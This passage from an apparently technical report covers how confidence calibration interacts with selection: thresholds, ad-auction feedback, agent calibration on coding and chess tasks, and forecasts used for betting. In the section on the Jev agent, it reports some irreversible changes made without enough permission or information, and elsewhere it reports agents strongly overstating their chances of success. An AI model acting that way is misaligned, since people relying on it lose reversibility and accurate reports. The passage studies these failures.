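Zollo and colleagues tested this on microscope images of cells and on distorted photographs, both different from the data they used for fitting. The figures in the last three rows are averages over coverage from 50% to 100%.

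| Method | Cells: ECE | Cells: accuracy | Photographs: ECE | Photographs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, all cases | 30.8 points | 27.4% | 7.1 points | 43.8% |
| Temperature scaling, all cases | 5.5 points | 27.4% | 4.1 points | 43.8% |
| Temperature scaling, most confident cases | 7.1 points | 35.3% | 4.8 points | 55.3% |
| Temperature first, then selector | 3.6 points | 21.9% | 3.0 points | 50.7% |
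| Temperature and selector together | 3.9 points | 21.8% | 2.6 points | 50.0% |

On the cells, temperature scaling alone removed most of the calibration error. The selector reduced it further but lowered accuracy by more than 5 points, because it tended to reject confident answers, which were more often right. On the photographs, the selector raised accuracy, but by less than simply accepting the most confident answers. Selecting by confidence therefore suits someone who wants as many right answers as possible, while a trained selector suits someone who needs accurate probabilities.

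Training both together was also not always better than training them in sequence. It was worse on the cells, probably because the shift in the data changed the best temperature. When the test data came from the same source as the labelled data, training them together gave lower calibration error.

### Moving the threshold instead

A user with a single yes-or-no decision may not need new confidence figures. Suppose a model's answers are right 10 percentage points less often than stated at every confidence level. A user who breaks even when 75% of answers are right can accept only those with a stated confidence of at least 85%, which has the same effect for that user as recalibration. Leaving the figures unchanged doesn't affect people who have already adjusted to them, but anyone who takes them at face value is still misled.

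It is less obvious what to do when the size of the error is known but not its direction. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most a user could lose compared with the best threshold in hindsight. Suppose the true chance of being right can differ from the stated confidence $s$ by up to $\alpha$ in either direction, and the user breaks even at $t$. The largest possible regret is proportional to

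- $s + \alpha - t$ if the user abstains and the answer was better than stated;
- $t - (s - \alpha)$ if the user accepts and the answer was worse than stated.

These are equal at $s = t$, so in the middle of the scale the best threshold is still the break-even point. A user who breaks even at 85% and allows for errors of up to 8 points should keep the threshold at 85%.

The answer changes near the ends of the scale because a probability can't be above 1 or below 0. If $s + \alpha$ is above 1, the user's largest possible regret from abstaining is $1 - t$. Accepting is then better only if $s$ is above $2t - (1 - \alpha)$. A user who breaks even at 95% and allows for errors of 8 points should accept only answers above 98%. With the same allowance for error, a doctor for whom treatment is worthwhile at a 5% risk should treat patients above a stated risk of 2%.

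If the 8 points limit the ECE, which is an average, rather than the error at each confidence level, a few answers could have a much larger error. The rule is then even more cautious, and the user who needs 95% accuracy should accept no answers.

Rothblum and Yona tested these cautious thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The thresholds improved decisions when the model had little training data. They also improved decisions for patients with low blood oxygen, for whom the model was poorly calibrated and some ordinary thresholds were worse than treating everyone or no one. But they made decisions worse when the model had enough data and the assumed error was too large. The method depends on a realistic estimate of the error among the cases the user will face.

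Different routes through a system may also need different thresholds. Zhuang and colleagues tested a model that reasoned on a tenth or a fifth of a set of difficult decisions in Chinese. With ordinary thresholds and a 5% error target, about 28% of the accepted answers that used reasoning were wrong. With separate thresholds for each route, the system accepted none of those answers and had an overall error of 4.6%.

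### When the correction changes what is selected

Correcting confidence can change which cases pass a threshold or win an auction, and the correction may be wrong for the new selection. McMahan and Muralidharan show that repeated correction may never settle. Their auction from the second section shows an ad if its bid times the prediction is at least 1. Two ads share a prediction, one with a click rate of 0.7 and a bid of 4, the other with a click rate of 0.1 and a bid of 2.

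| Prediction for both ads | Ads shown | Click rate on the ads shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or above | Both | 0.4 |
| 0.25 to just under 0.5 | Only the first | 0.7 |
| Below 0.25 | None | None |

Raising the prediction from 0.4 to the observed click rate of 0.7 brings back the second ad, and the click rate falls to 0.4. The next correction starts the cycle again. Neither more data nor smaller corrections would help, because whenever any ads are shown, the prediction differs from the resulting click rate.

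In other cases the process settles on a bad result. Suppose there is one ad with a click rate of 0.5 and a bid of 2, 100 ads that users always click on with bids of 1.9, and 100 ads that users never click on with bids of 1.8. Showing an ad costs 1, and all the ads again share a prediction. At a prediction of 0.54, the auction shows the first 101 ads and gains a value of 90. But the observed click rate is nearly 1, so the developers raise the prediction, and the auction also shows the 100 ads that users never click on. The click rate drops to 0.5. When the developers lower the prediction to match, only the first ad qualifies. The prediction is now perfectly calibrated because it equals that ad's click rate, but the auction's value has fallen to zero.

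There can also be many calibrated predictions, each leading to a different set of ads, so the result depends on where the process starts. If only one ad can win, a calibrated correction may again not exist. Finding the highest-value correction is then NP-hard even if the true click rates are known, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

McMahan and Muralidharan also give conditions that rule out these problems. If an auction shows every ad above a threshold, the condition is that, among ads with the same original prediction, the average click rate does not vary with the bid. A single correction fitted to all candidates is then calibrated for the ads shown and maximizes the auction's value. If only one ad can win, the average click rate among ads with the same prediction must not vary with any combination of bid and search query. Both conditions resemble the covariance condition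 from the second section. McMahan and Muralidharan consider them strong but realistic, and suggest testing them with randomized experiments that change the mix of ads shown.

The data used to fit the correction also matters. Microsoft fits its correction on ads that reach the auction, whether or not they win, so a change in which ads win doesn't directly change the labelled sample. Somani and colleagues say this weakens the feedback but doesn't remove it, so they recommend refitting the correction periodically.

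### When to refit and what to monitor

A correction needs to be checked again whenever the selected cases change. They can change when the model or a filter is updated, when the number of candidates or the share of cases sent to reasoning changes, when users bring new kinds of tasks, and when the correction itself is launched. The check after launch is easy to forget because the correction was accurate on the data used to fit it.

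A team can measure coverage and the distribution of scores without labels, so it can watch them continuously for early signs of change. It can use regular random audits to measure the signed gap and the ECE at the decision point and at each later stage. If successive corrections keep moving the scores up and down, the team may have a cycle like the one in the two-ad example, which another refit won't fix. The team would need to include the missing information, such as the bid, in the correction or change the selection rule.

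The audits also have to include cases where the correction stops the model's output from being used. With its confidence corrected to 0.60, the email assistant stops sending replies, so customers provide no further evidence of whether its answers are correct. A later version of the model might answer 90% of these questions correctly, but the old correction would still block its replies, and only checking the unsent drafts would reveal this.

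## Testing agents that decide for themselves when to act

In the systems described so far, a threshold, a filter or a person decided which of a model's outputs to use. An agent is a language model that makes this decision itself as it carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or placing an order. At each step, it can also ask the user a question or stop. Nobody writes down in advance the rule it uses to decide, so testers have to record what the agent does to find out which outputs it acts on.

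For every step, the record needs the agent's confidence before the action, the action it chose and the eventual outcome. With all three, testers can tell apart three kinds of failure:

- The agent's confidence is wrong at the moment it acts.
- The agent's action contradicts its confidence.
- The agent's confidence reflects how hard the task is, but not whether the current attempt will succeed.

### What to record

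A single confidence figure may not show what the agent is unsure about. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a user who asks for a shirt without mentioning a colour or size. The agent should proceed carefully if it is unsure because many shirts look alike, but ask if it is unsure because the request is incomplete. Matsnev's prompt therefore has the agent report its confidence in its action separately from its uncertainty about the request. If that uncertainty reaches a threshold, the agent asks the user for details.

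Matsnev tested this with five models, including GPT-5.1, on simulated household tasks, half of which lacked important details. The F1 score combines the share of an agent's questions that were necessary with the share of necessary questions it asked. The agents' F1 scores were 73% higher on average than with a prompt that asked for one confidence figure.

Testers also need to separate confidence in the next step from confidence in the whole task. For a shopping agent, the record of one step might look like this:

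| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the action | 0.95 that this listing is a blue cotton shirt |
| Confidence in the whole task | 0.70 that the user will keep the shirt |
| Uncertainty about the request | 0.60, because the user gave no size |
| Possible actions | Buy, keep searching, ask the user, stop |
| Action chosen | Buy |
| Outcome of the step | Right listing |
| Outcome of the task | The user returned the shirt because it was too small |

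A tester can get the agent's confidence figures in two ways. The agent can state its confidence in the same response as its action, but choosing the action may influence the figure. The tester can also ask in a separate call, but then the figure comes from a different context. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, cites a test in which asking a second time about an unchanged situation flipped 34.8% of answers.

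Some entries will be missing, and not at random. In Joshi's experiment, a model playing a version of chess gave a usable move and usable probabilities in 86% of its first 25 turns but only 48% of the next 25. Calibration figures from the usable responses would mostly reflect the early game, so the record should include the failed responses too.

### Confidence over many steps

An agent's confidence can be calibrated at every step and still be misleading about the whole task's chance of success. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent that takes two steps and states 50% confidence in each. If both steps succeed when the same coin flip lands heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the task never succeeds. The agent is calibrated on each step in both cases, but multiplying its two confidences gives a 25% chance of completing the task, which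 is wrong in either case.

For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2,$$

where $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of the outcome of step $i$.

On long tasks, the correlation between failures can matter a lot. If 20 steps each succeed 98% of the time and their failures are independent, all 20 succeed in 67% of runs. If the failures always occur together, the figure is 98%, and if no two ever occur in the same run, it is 60%. These calculations assume that one failed step ruins the task, which isn't true of an agent that can try again.

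Lin and colleagues measured the correlation in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. It was positive for both models they tested, and multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the success rate of runs longer than a few steps. It is simpler to ask the agent for its confidence in the whole task and compare that with the outcome.

This comparison has to be separate for each stage of the task. Suppose an agent always states a 50% chance of success:

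| Checkpoint | Runs still going | Runs that eventually succeed | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 100 | 60 (60%) | +10 points |
| Step 40 | 40 | 10 (25%) | −25 points |
| Both together | 140 | 70 (50%) | 0 points |

The agent appears perfectly calibrated when the checkpoints are combined, but it is far too confident at step 40. The runs that reach step 40 are a selected set, because the agent has already finished many of the easier tasks. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in runs of up to 50 steps, where combining the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

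### Wrong confidence at the moment of action

Joshi used a chess variant to test a model's confidence at the moment it acts. In this variant, each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated the probability that particular enemy pieces were royal, while the program kept a hidden log of which pieces really were.

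Over 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 0.5 probability of being royal. Only one was royal. The model was right about none of the 22 pieces in the first batch of games and one of the 40 in a second batch, which was run to check the result.

These captures accounted for about 99% of the calibration deficit in each batch. Joshi defines the deficit as the model's Brier score on captured pieces minus the score of a uniform guess, which gives every remaining enemy piece the same probability. The model scored 0.145 and the uniform guess 0.020. Some of the concentration comes from squaring the errors, since a probability of 0.70 on a wrong answer adds 0.49 to the squared error and a probability of 0.05 adds only 0.0025. But anyone who let the model act alone above a threshold of 0.5 would have got exactly these captures.

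The selection explains part of the low success rate. Joshi points out that pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be the hidden royal piece. Capturing the royal piece also ends the game, so each game can have many wrong captures but only one correct capture. The uniform guess could score 0.020 only if very few captured pieces were royal, probably about 2% or fewer. The pieces the model was confident about were apparently no more likely to be royal than the others it captured.

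But selection isn't the whole explanation. Joshi also scored the probabilities from every turn after the opening, whether or not a capture followed, and these also scored worse than the uniform guess. No method Joshi tried reliably beat the uniform guess against this opponent, not even one with access to the game's internal state, so locating the royal piece may have been impossible. Even so, the model could have been calibrated by stating low probabilities.

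The result comes mainly from one small model, which was also the worst calibrated of the fifteen that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested. Four other configurations did better on far fewer captures:

| Configuration | Confident captures | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 (2%) | 0–9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 (14%) | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 (29%) | 15–49% |
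| Gemini 3 Flash, longer responses allowed | 10 | 4 (40%) | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 (50%) | 22–79% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made only eight captures, too few to tell whether it is badly overconfident or close to calibrated. All the games were also against a single opponent, a fixed program of moderate strength.

A record of wins and losses would not have revealed the problem. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave one piece a 70% probability of being royal, another 20%, and a third zero. It then captured the third piece for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece was royal.

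#### Coding agents

Larger models are overconfident on more practical tasks. *SWE-bench* is a family of benchmarks in which agents fix problems in real software projects. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a difficult version. Agents running the same models then reviewed the finished changes, without being able to run the tests, and estimated the chance that each was correct.

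| Model | Mean stated confidence | Tasks solved | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | −38 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | −55 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | −34 points |

Across all models and prompts, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher. The three models solved 28% of the tasks on average, so out of every 100 changes, a threshold of 0.7 would accept about 45 of the 72 wrong ones. Even if it also accepted all 28 correct ones, only 38% of the accepted changes would be right. Prompting the reviewers to be adversarial reduced the share of failed tasks with estimates this high from 72% to 45%.

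Working on a task doesn't necessarily make an agent's confidence more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, an easier version of the tests. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their confidence at first rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which made it better at ranking those tasks above the ones they would fail. It then rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, and in the later steps their AUROC, which measures this ranking, was lower than at the start. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

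Part of the difficulty is that a faulty code change often shows no sign of being wrong. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes failures on SWE-bench Verified as largely silent and hard to foresee, and its method of estimating confidence from past experience had only a small advantage on that benchmark.

These coding results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Coding agents have improved since then, so the gaps may now be different. But the problem remained in mid-2026, when ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had a signed gap of −51 points on the open mathematical problems described in the first section.

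#### Search tools and code tools

The tools an agent uses can also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, either a search engine for factual questions or a code interpreter for mathematics. They compared the model without tools, with tools it was prompted to use, and with tools it was trained to use. The table shows its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

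| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident, though its confidence in them was still very high at 0.87. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search returns noisy text that seems to support an answer, while running code gives definite feedback. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the model never used both tools on the same questions. It would also need repeating on current models, which are much larger and search better.

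### Actions that contradict the stated confidence

An agent with accurate confidence can still act badly if its actions don't match that confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, call this mismatch the action-belief gap. They asked seven models for their confidence in one conversation and gave them a decision to make in another.

In the betting test, the models estimated the probability of real future events. They then saw a market price and had to choose a side and an amount to bet. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it when the market says 40%. No model bet on the side favoured by its own estimate more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their estimates in most cases. Inability to do the calculation doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models bet perfectly on a fair coin. (Whether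 betting on a model's forecasts makes a profit is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

The market price is new information, so a model has good reason to revise its estimate after seeing it. Revision could explain smaller bets, but not bets on the opposite side, unless the model came to think the event was even less likely than the market did. If a model moves part of the way from 70% towards a market price of 40%, its estimate is still above the price, so it should still bet on the event.

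The other two tests had less extreme results. In one, the models could look up answers to factual questions with a search tool that the prompt described as reliable. They generally searched more when they were less confident, but the relationship was moderate, and almost absent for some models. In the other test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model would give up its low-confidence answers more readily than its high-confidence ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came closest to this, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models.

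Good calibration did not reliably predict consistent behavior. The average rank correlation between the two across the tests was only 0.17. The seven models tested are now old, and a sample that small makes this figure very uncertain.

#### Evidence that decisions follow confidence

Barkan and colleagues found much better agreement between models' decisions and their estimated chances of success. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those the model could complete would earn $0.50 per contract offered. The models decided roughly as a rational, somewhat risk-averse person would with the same estimates, but the estimates were too high, which made the decisions worse than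 they could have been.

The difference may come from the methods. Barkan and colleagues asked for the confidence and the decision in the same conversation, so the model could base one on the other, while Pal and colleagues asked for them in separate conversations. Barkan and colleagues also estimated each model's attitude to risk from its decisions, which makes those decisions more likely to look rational. An agent's actions may therefore match its stated confidence more closely when it states that confidence just before acting than when the confidence comes from an earlier test.

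Some models also learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. It mostly became more cautious. Its stated confidence fell only a little, and it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit.

If an agent does act on its stated probabilities, correcting them should improve its decisions. This is the idea of Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. Their agent can answer a factual question directly or search first, which reduces the reward for a right answer. The agent should search if

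$$\gamma \times \Pr(\text{right after searching}) \ge \Pr(\text{right without searching}),$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of the reward left after the search. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and a 70% chance of being right after searching, the search is worth 0.56. An agent that states 90% but is right 30% of the time would answer directly and earn only 0.30 on average.

Ding and colleagues fit an isotonic regression to the model's stated confidence, which cuts its ECE on the PopQA questions from 61.8 to 2.9 points. They then put the corrected confidence in the prompt before the agent decides, and report that this improves the balance between accuracy and cost. A developer who corrects the confidence only in the logs would not get this benefit, because the agent would decide without the corrected figure.

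#### More action with the same confidence

What an agent sees can change how often it acts while hardly changing its stated probabilities. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the older Claude Haiku 4.5, whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could answer with a probability, search for more information, or decline to answer because nobody could know. The outcomes were close to a coin toss, so Aggarwal counted every answer as a mistake.

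| Information shown | Models answered | Average distance of stated probability from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 6.5% | 4.7 points |
| Question and a full panel of market indicators | 54.0% | 7.7 points |

The share of answers rose by 48 percentage points, while the stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%. When the models answered after seeing the full panel, their probabilities had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always saying 50%.

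In a separate experiment, Aggarwal replaced every number on the panel with figures from another date. Models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel of real figures, 37.6% with a full real panel and 36.8% with a full fabricated one. The full fabricated panel therefore raised the answer rate by about 12 points, not 48, and the full real panel raised it by about 13.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Three Claude models produced most of the effect, going from 1.4% with the short panel to 40.3% with either full panel. Three other models nearly always answered, and four never did, although one of the four gave mostly unreadable responses.

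It is debatable whether these answers contradict the models' confidence. The models were invited to make their best probabilistic call, and saying 53% about a near coin toss is not reckless. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points from 50%, the share of answers with the full panel fell from 54% to 7.5%. The experiment also set no payoffs, so there was no break-even point that would make answering irrational. But the experiment does show that an irrelevant feature of the display can change which cases are acted on, and that a tester who recorded only the probabilities would barely notice the change.

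Instructing the models to decide first whether anyone could know the answer reduced the share of answers with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%. A similarly long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. The models could therefore recognise unpredictable questions, but often didn't do so before answering.

Aggarwal also trained a small model on 540 artificial cases, mostly about things like dice and coins. The trained model answered none of the original share-price questions. The training failed when the required format left no room for reasoning. In one such test, a model trained on a slightly different set of cases answered all 48 unpredictable questions.

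### Confidence that recognises hard tasks but not failing attempts

An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell good attempts at a task from bad ones. Suppose it solves task A in 90% of attempts and task B in 10%, and always reports those rates as its confidence. With equally many attempts at each, its AUROC across both tasks is 0.90. But it gives every attempt at A the same confidence, so its AUROC among those attempts is 0.50.

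Such confidence is useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person, but not for deciding whether to abandon the current attempt and start again, or which of five attempts at one task to submit.

The length of a run can also make confidence look informative when it isn't. If successful runs take 10 steps and failed ones take 50, a score that starts at the same value in every run and falls by the same amount at each step has an AUROC of 0.90 over all steps, because only failed runs continue past step 10. At any one of the first 10 steps, its AUROC is 0.50.

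Hathidara designed tests to separate these effects, using agents that stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The agents used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Training rewarded each stated confidence $c$ with $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This reward is one minus the Brier score.

In live ALFWorld runs, this training cut ECE from 42 points to between 5 and 12. Much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so the best did somewhat better than that and the worst only matched it.

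ECE and the overall Brier score therefore can't show whether the agent learned to recognise success. Hathidara also compared AUROC in the first three steps, where the length of the run gives nothing away:

| What the confidence has to rank | Untrained | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of successful attempts above steps of failed ones, on any task | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Easier tasks above harder ones | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
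| Successful attempts above failed ones at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The training made the agents better at recognising early which tasks they would fail, but not detectably better at telling which attempts at the same task would succeed. The second comparison could have missed a small improvement because it used at most 20 tasks for each agent. In the remaining tasks, the agent's attempts either all succeeded or all failed. In TextWorld, another text-based game, the same training improved the ranking of attempts at the same task in the first few steps, but the improvement disappeared over the full run.

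Hathidara obtained the largest gains offline, by training on recorded runs and testing on other recordings. After training, the most confident tenth of steps were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful run, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before. But each task had only one recording, so Hathidara could not compare attempts at the same task.

Length again explained part of the result. A predictor using only the step number and the length of the agent's response had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 across three environments, and it matched or beat the trained confidence in two of them. After Hathidara controlled for both variables, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained confidence was near chance, so the two variables don't explain all of the gain from training.

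Another approach estimates the agent's chance of success from the whole run, without changing the agent. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculate 48 features from the probabilities of the words the agent wrote at each step, such as how those probabilities changed between steps, and fit a logistic regression to labelled runs. The table compares the regression's results with the agents' stated confidence.

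| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 12.1 points | 6.8 points | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.4 points | 10.2 points | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 65.6 points | 3.1 points | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On the hardest questions, ECE fell by more than 60 points, while the ranking of answers by confidence barely improved. The drop in ECE came mostly from reflecting how the agents usually fail on such questions. A user could avoid trusting the answers, but would still have trouble finding the few that were right. The method also needs word probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and it gives its estimate only after the run ends.

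### Good decisions with imperfect calibration

An agent can also make good decisions when its confidence figures are clearly inaccurate. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, Wu and Lim (2026) built an agent that uses Jev, a fast model that chooses an action from a fixed list and gives a confidence. If the confidence is at least 0.5 and the action needs no further writing or reasoning, the agent carries it out. Otherwise it calls a larger language model.

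On 100 simulated tasks, Jev's confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.9 points. But of the 251 decisions the agent carried out on Jev's choice alone, 250 were valid, and the one mistake was harmless. The agent completed 95 of the tasks, compared with 88 for the larger model working alone, and called the larger model 73% less often.

The high ECE did no harm because, as the fourth section explained, underconfidence in accepted outputs doesn't hurt a program that only compares confidence with a threshold. When 99.6% of the accepted decisions are right, their confidence can't be much too high, so any large calibration error among them must be underconfidence. Confidence also ranked the decisions well enough to send most of the difficult ones to the larger model.

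One mistake in 251 decisions is an observed result and doesn't carry the kind of guarantee described in the section on thresholds. If the decisions were independent, the true error rate could be as high as 1.9% with 95% confidence, and the uncertainty is larger because many decisions came from the same task. Wu and Lim repeated the experiment with three different larger models. Each time, Jev handled the same 66 tasks without help and succeeded on all of them, but these runs used the same 100 tasks.

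On an outside test, Jev chose the right software function 98.4% of the time when a call was appropriate, but it was right only 52% of the time when it had to decide whether to call any function. Its wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.78, so even a stricter threshold of 0.7 would have allowed many of them. A threshold that works for choosing between tools can therefore fail for deciding whether to act.

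Further tests by Wu and Lim point to the same weakness. Of 208 errors in 1,440 decisions, 192 concerned whether the agent had enough permission or information to go ahead. There were no errors in the 720 decisions about routine matters such as choosing a tool or looking something up.

The consequences of an error also depended on which other actions were available. In one experiment, each decision included a tempting wrong option, either an irreversible change or a request for more information. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases, at 83% and 84%. But Jev wrongly made an irreversible change in 10% of decisions when the tempting option was such a change, and in 1.7% when it was a request for information. The record of an agent's actions should therefore include whether each one is reversible, and testers should measure calibration separately for the irreversible ones.

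## Testing forecasts that are used to place bets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A contract at 40 cents breaks even if the event has a 40% chance, so traders read the price as a probability. Someone who trusts a forecast of 60% would buy at 40 cents and expect to make 20 cents, but would have no reason to trade if the forecast were also 40%. A bettor's acted-on set is therefore the questions where forecast and price disagree. (The bettor here follows the forecast, unlike the models described earlier that bet against their own estimates.)

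### A calibrated forecaster with nothing to gain

Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 questions a 60% chance of "yes", and 600 of them resolve "yes", so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The market correctly prices Yes contracts at 40 cents on half of the questions and 80 cents on the other half. A bettor who relies on the forecasts buys Yes contracts on the first half and No contracts, which cost 20 cents, on the second.

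| Price of Yes | Questions | Came true | Contract bought | Stated chance of winning | Actual chance | Expected profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 500 | 200 | Yes, at 40 cents | 60% | 40% | 20 cents | 0 |
| 0.80 | 500 | 400 | No, at 20 cents | 40% | 20% | 20 cents | 0 |

The bettor expects to make $200 and makes nothing. With a fee of one cent per contract, the bettor loses $10.

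The forecaster is calibrated given its forecast, but not given its forecast and the price. That would require

$$\Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{forecast} = p,\ \text{price} = q) = p$$

wherever the bettor trades. The price contains information that the forecast lacks, and the bettor uses the price to choose a side, so the covariance condition from the second section fails. For the contracts bought, the profit per contract before costs is

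$$\text{profit} = (\text{stated chance} - \text{price}) + \text{signed gap}.$$

Here the expected profit is 20 − 20 = 0 cents. A bettor can make money with an overconfident forecast, as long as the overconfidence is smaller than the disagreement with the price. But a large disagreement often means the forecast is wrong, which is an example of the winner's curse.

A direct test is to predict outcomes from the forecast and the price together. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports this test for a system based on language models. On a set of questions where the market was more accurate than the system, the best weighted average of forecast and price put about a third of the weight on the forecast and was more accurate than either alone. With that weight, an apparent profit of 20 cents shrinks to about 7 cents. In the example above, the forecast's weight would be zero.

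Real prices are not always correct. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that their calibration differs between subjects, and that pooling subjects can hide large differences. A forecaster may therefore have an advantage in one subject and none in another.

### Models that were better calibrated than the market and still lost

In the Prophet Arena test, language models give probabilities for live questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) report results for 23 model versions on 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports. They simulated a $1 bet on every contract, choosing Yes or No based on which was better value under the model's forecast.

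Eighteen of the 23 forecasters had a lower ECE than the market prices, but none broke even. The table shows some of them, with ranks that count the market as a 24th forecaster.

| Forecaster | ECE (points) | Rank by ECE | Returned per $1 bet | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.0 | 1 | $0.96 ± 0.11 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 3.6 | 2 | $0.87 ± 0.04 | 19 |
| Grok 4 | 4.3 | 5 | $0.86 ± 0.05 | 21 |
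| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.4 | 11 | $0.98 ± 0.09 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | 12 | $0.97 ± 0.10 | 2 |
| Market prices | 6.9 | 19 | $0.90 ± 0.04 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5 | 24 | $0.88 ± 0.06 | 14 |

The ranking by return is uncertain because the margins of error are wide. DeepSeek-R1 had almost four times Grok 4's calibration error but did not lose detectably more. The market's forecast returned 90 cents per dollar bet. A bettor who agrees with the market has no advantage, so the missing 10 cents roughly measure the cost of betting, though they also include any bias in the prices.

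Yang and colleagues prove that a calibrated forecaster whose disagreements with the market are symmetric earns equal returns on Yes and No contracts. Their proof assumes that the price adds no information about the outcome once the forecast is known. Under that assumption, the bettor earns the full apparent profit on both sides. In the example above, the assumption fails and both returns are zero.

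The models in Prophet Arena also saw recent news and the current market prices. A model can look well calibrated by staying close to an accurate price, but then its differences from that price, which are what a bettor acts on, are mostly mistakes. Calibration can be much worse without this information. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) used a test called KalshiBench to give five models 300 Kalshi questions without prices or news. ECE ranged from 12.0 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for GPT-5.2, and only Claude did better than always forecasting the base rate.

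The highest of these figures may be inflated. The prompt asked for confidence that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a confidence below 50% only once, so it probably often reported confidence in its own answer instead. Under that reading, its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy was 65%, a signed gap of −15 points.

KalshiBench involved no betting, and beating the base rate is much easier than beating the market price. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and also did not compare them with prices. Four Claude models improved on the base rate's Brier score by only 0.024 to 0.033.

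### Four models and a bookmaker

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), four models forecast all 104 matches and could stake up to $100 of virtual money on each. None matched the Brier score of the bookmaker's odds, though the best came very close.

| Model | ECE of top pick (points) | Bets | Return | Share of bets against the favourite | Return on those bets |
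|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8 | 103 | +3.7% | 14% | −12% |
| Grok | 9.7 | 104 | +10.3% | 5% | +33% |
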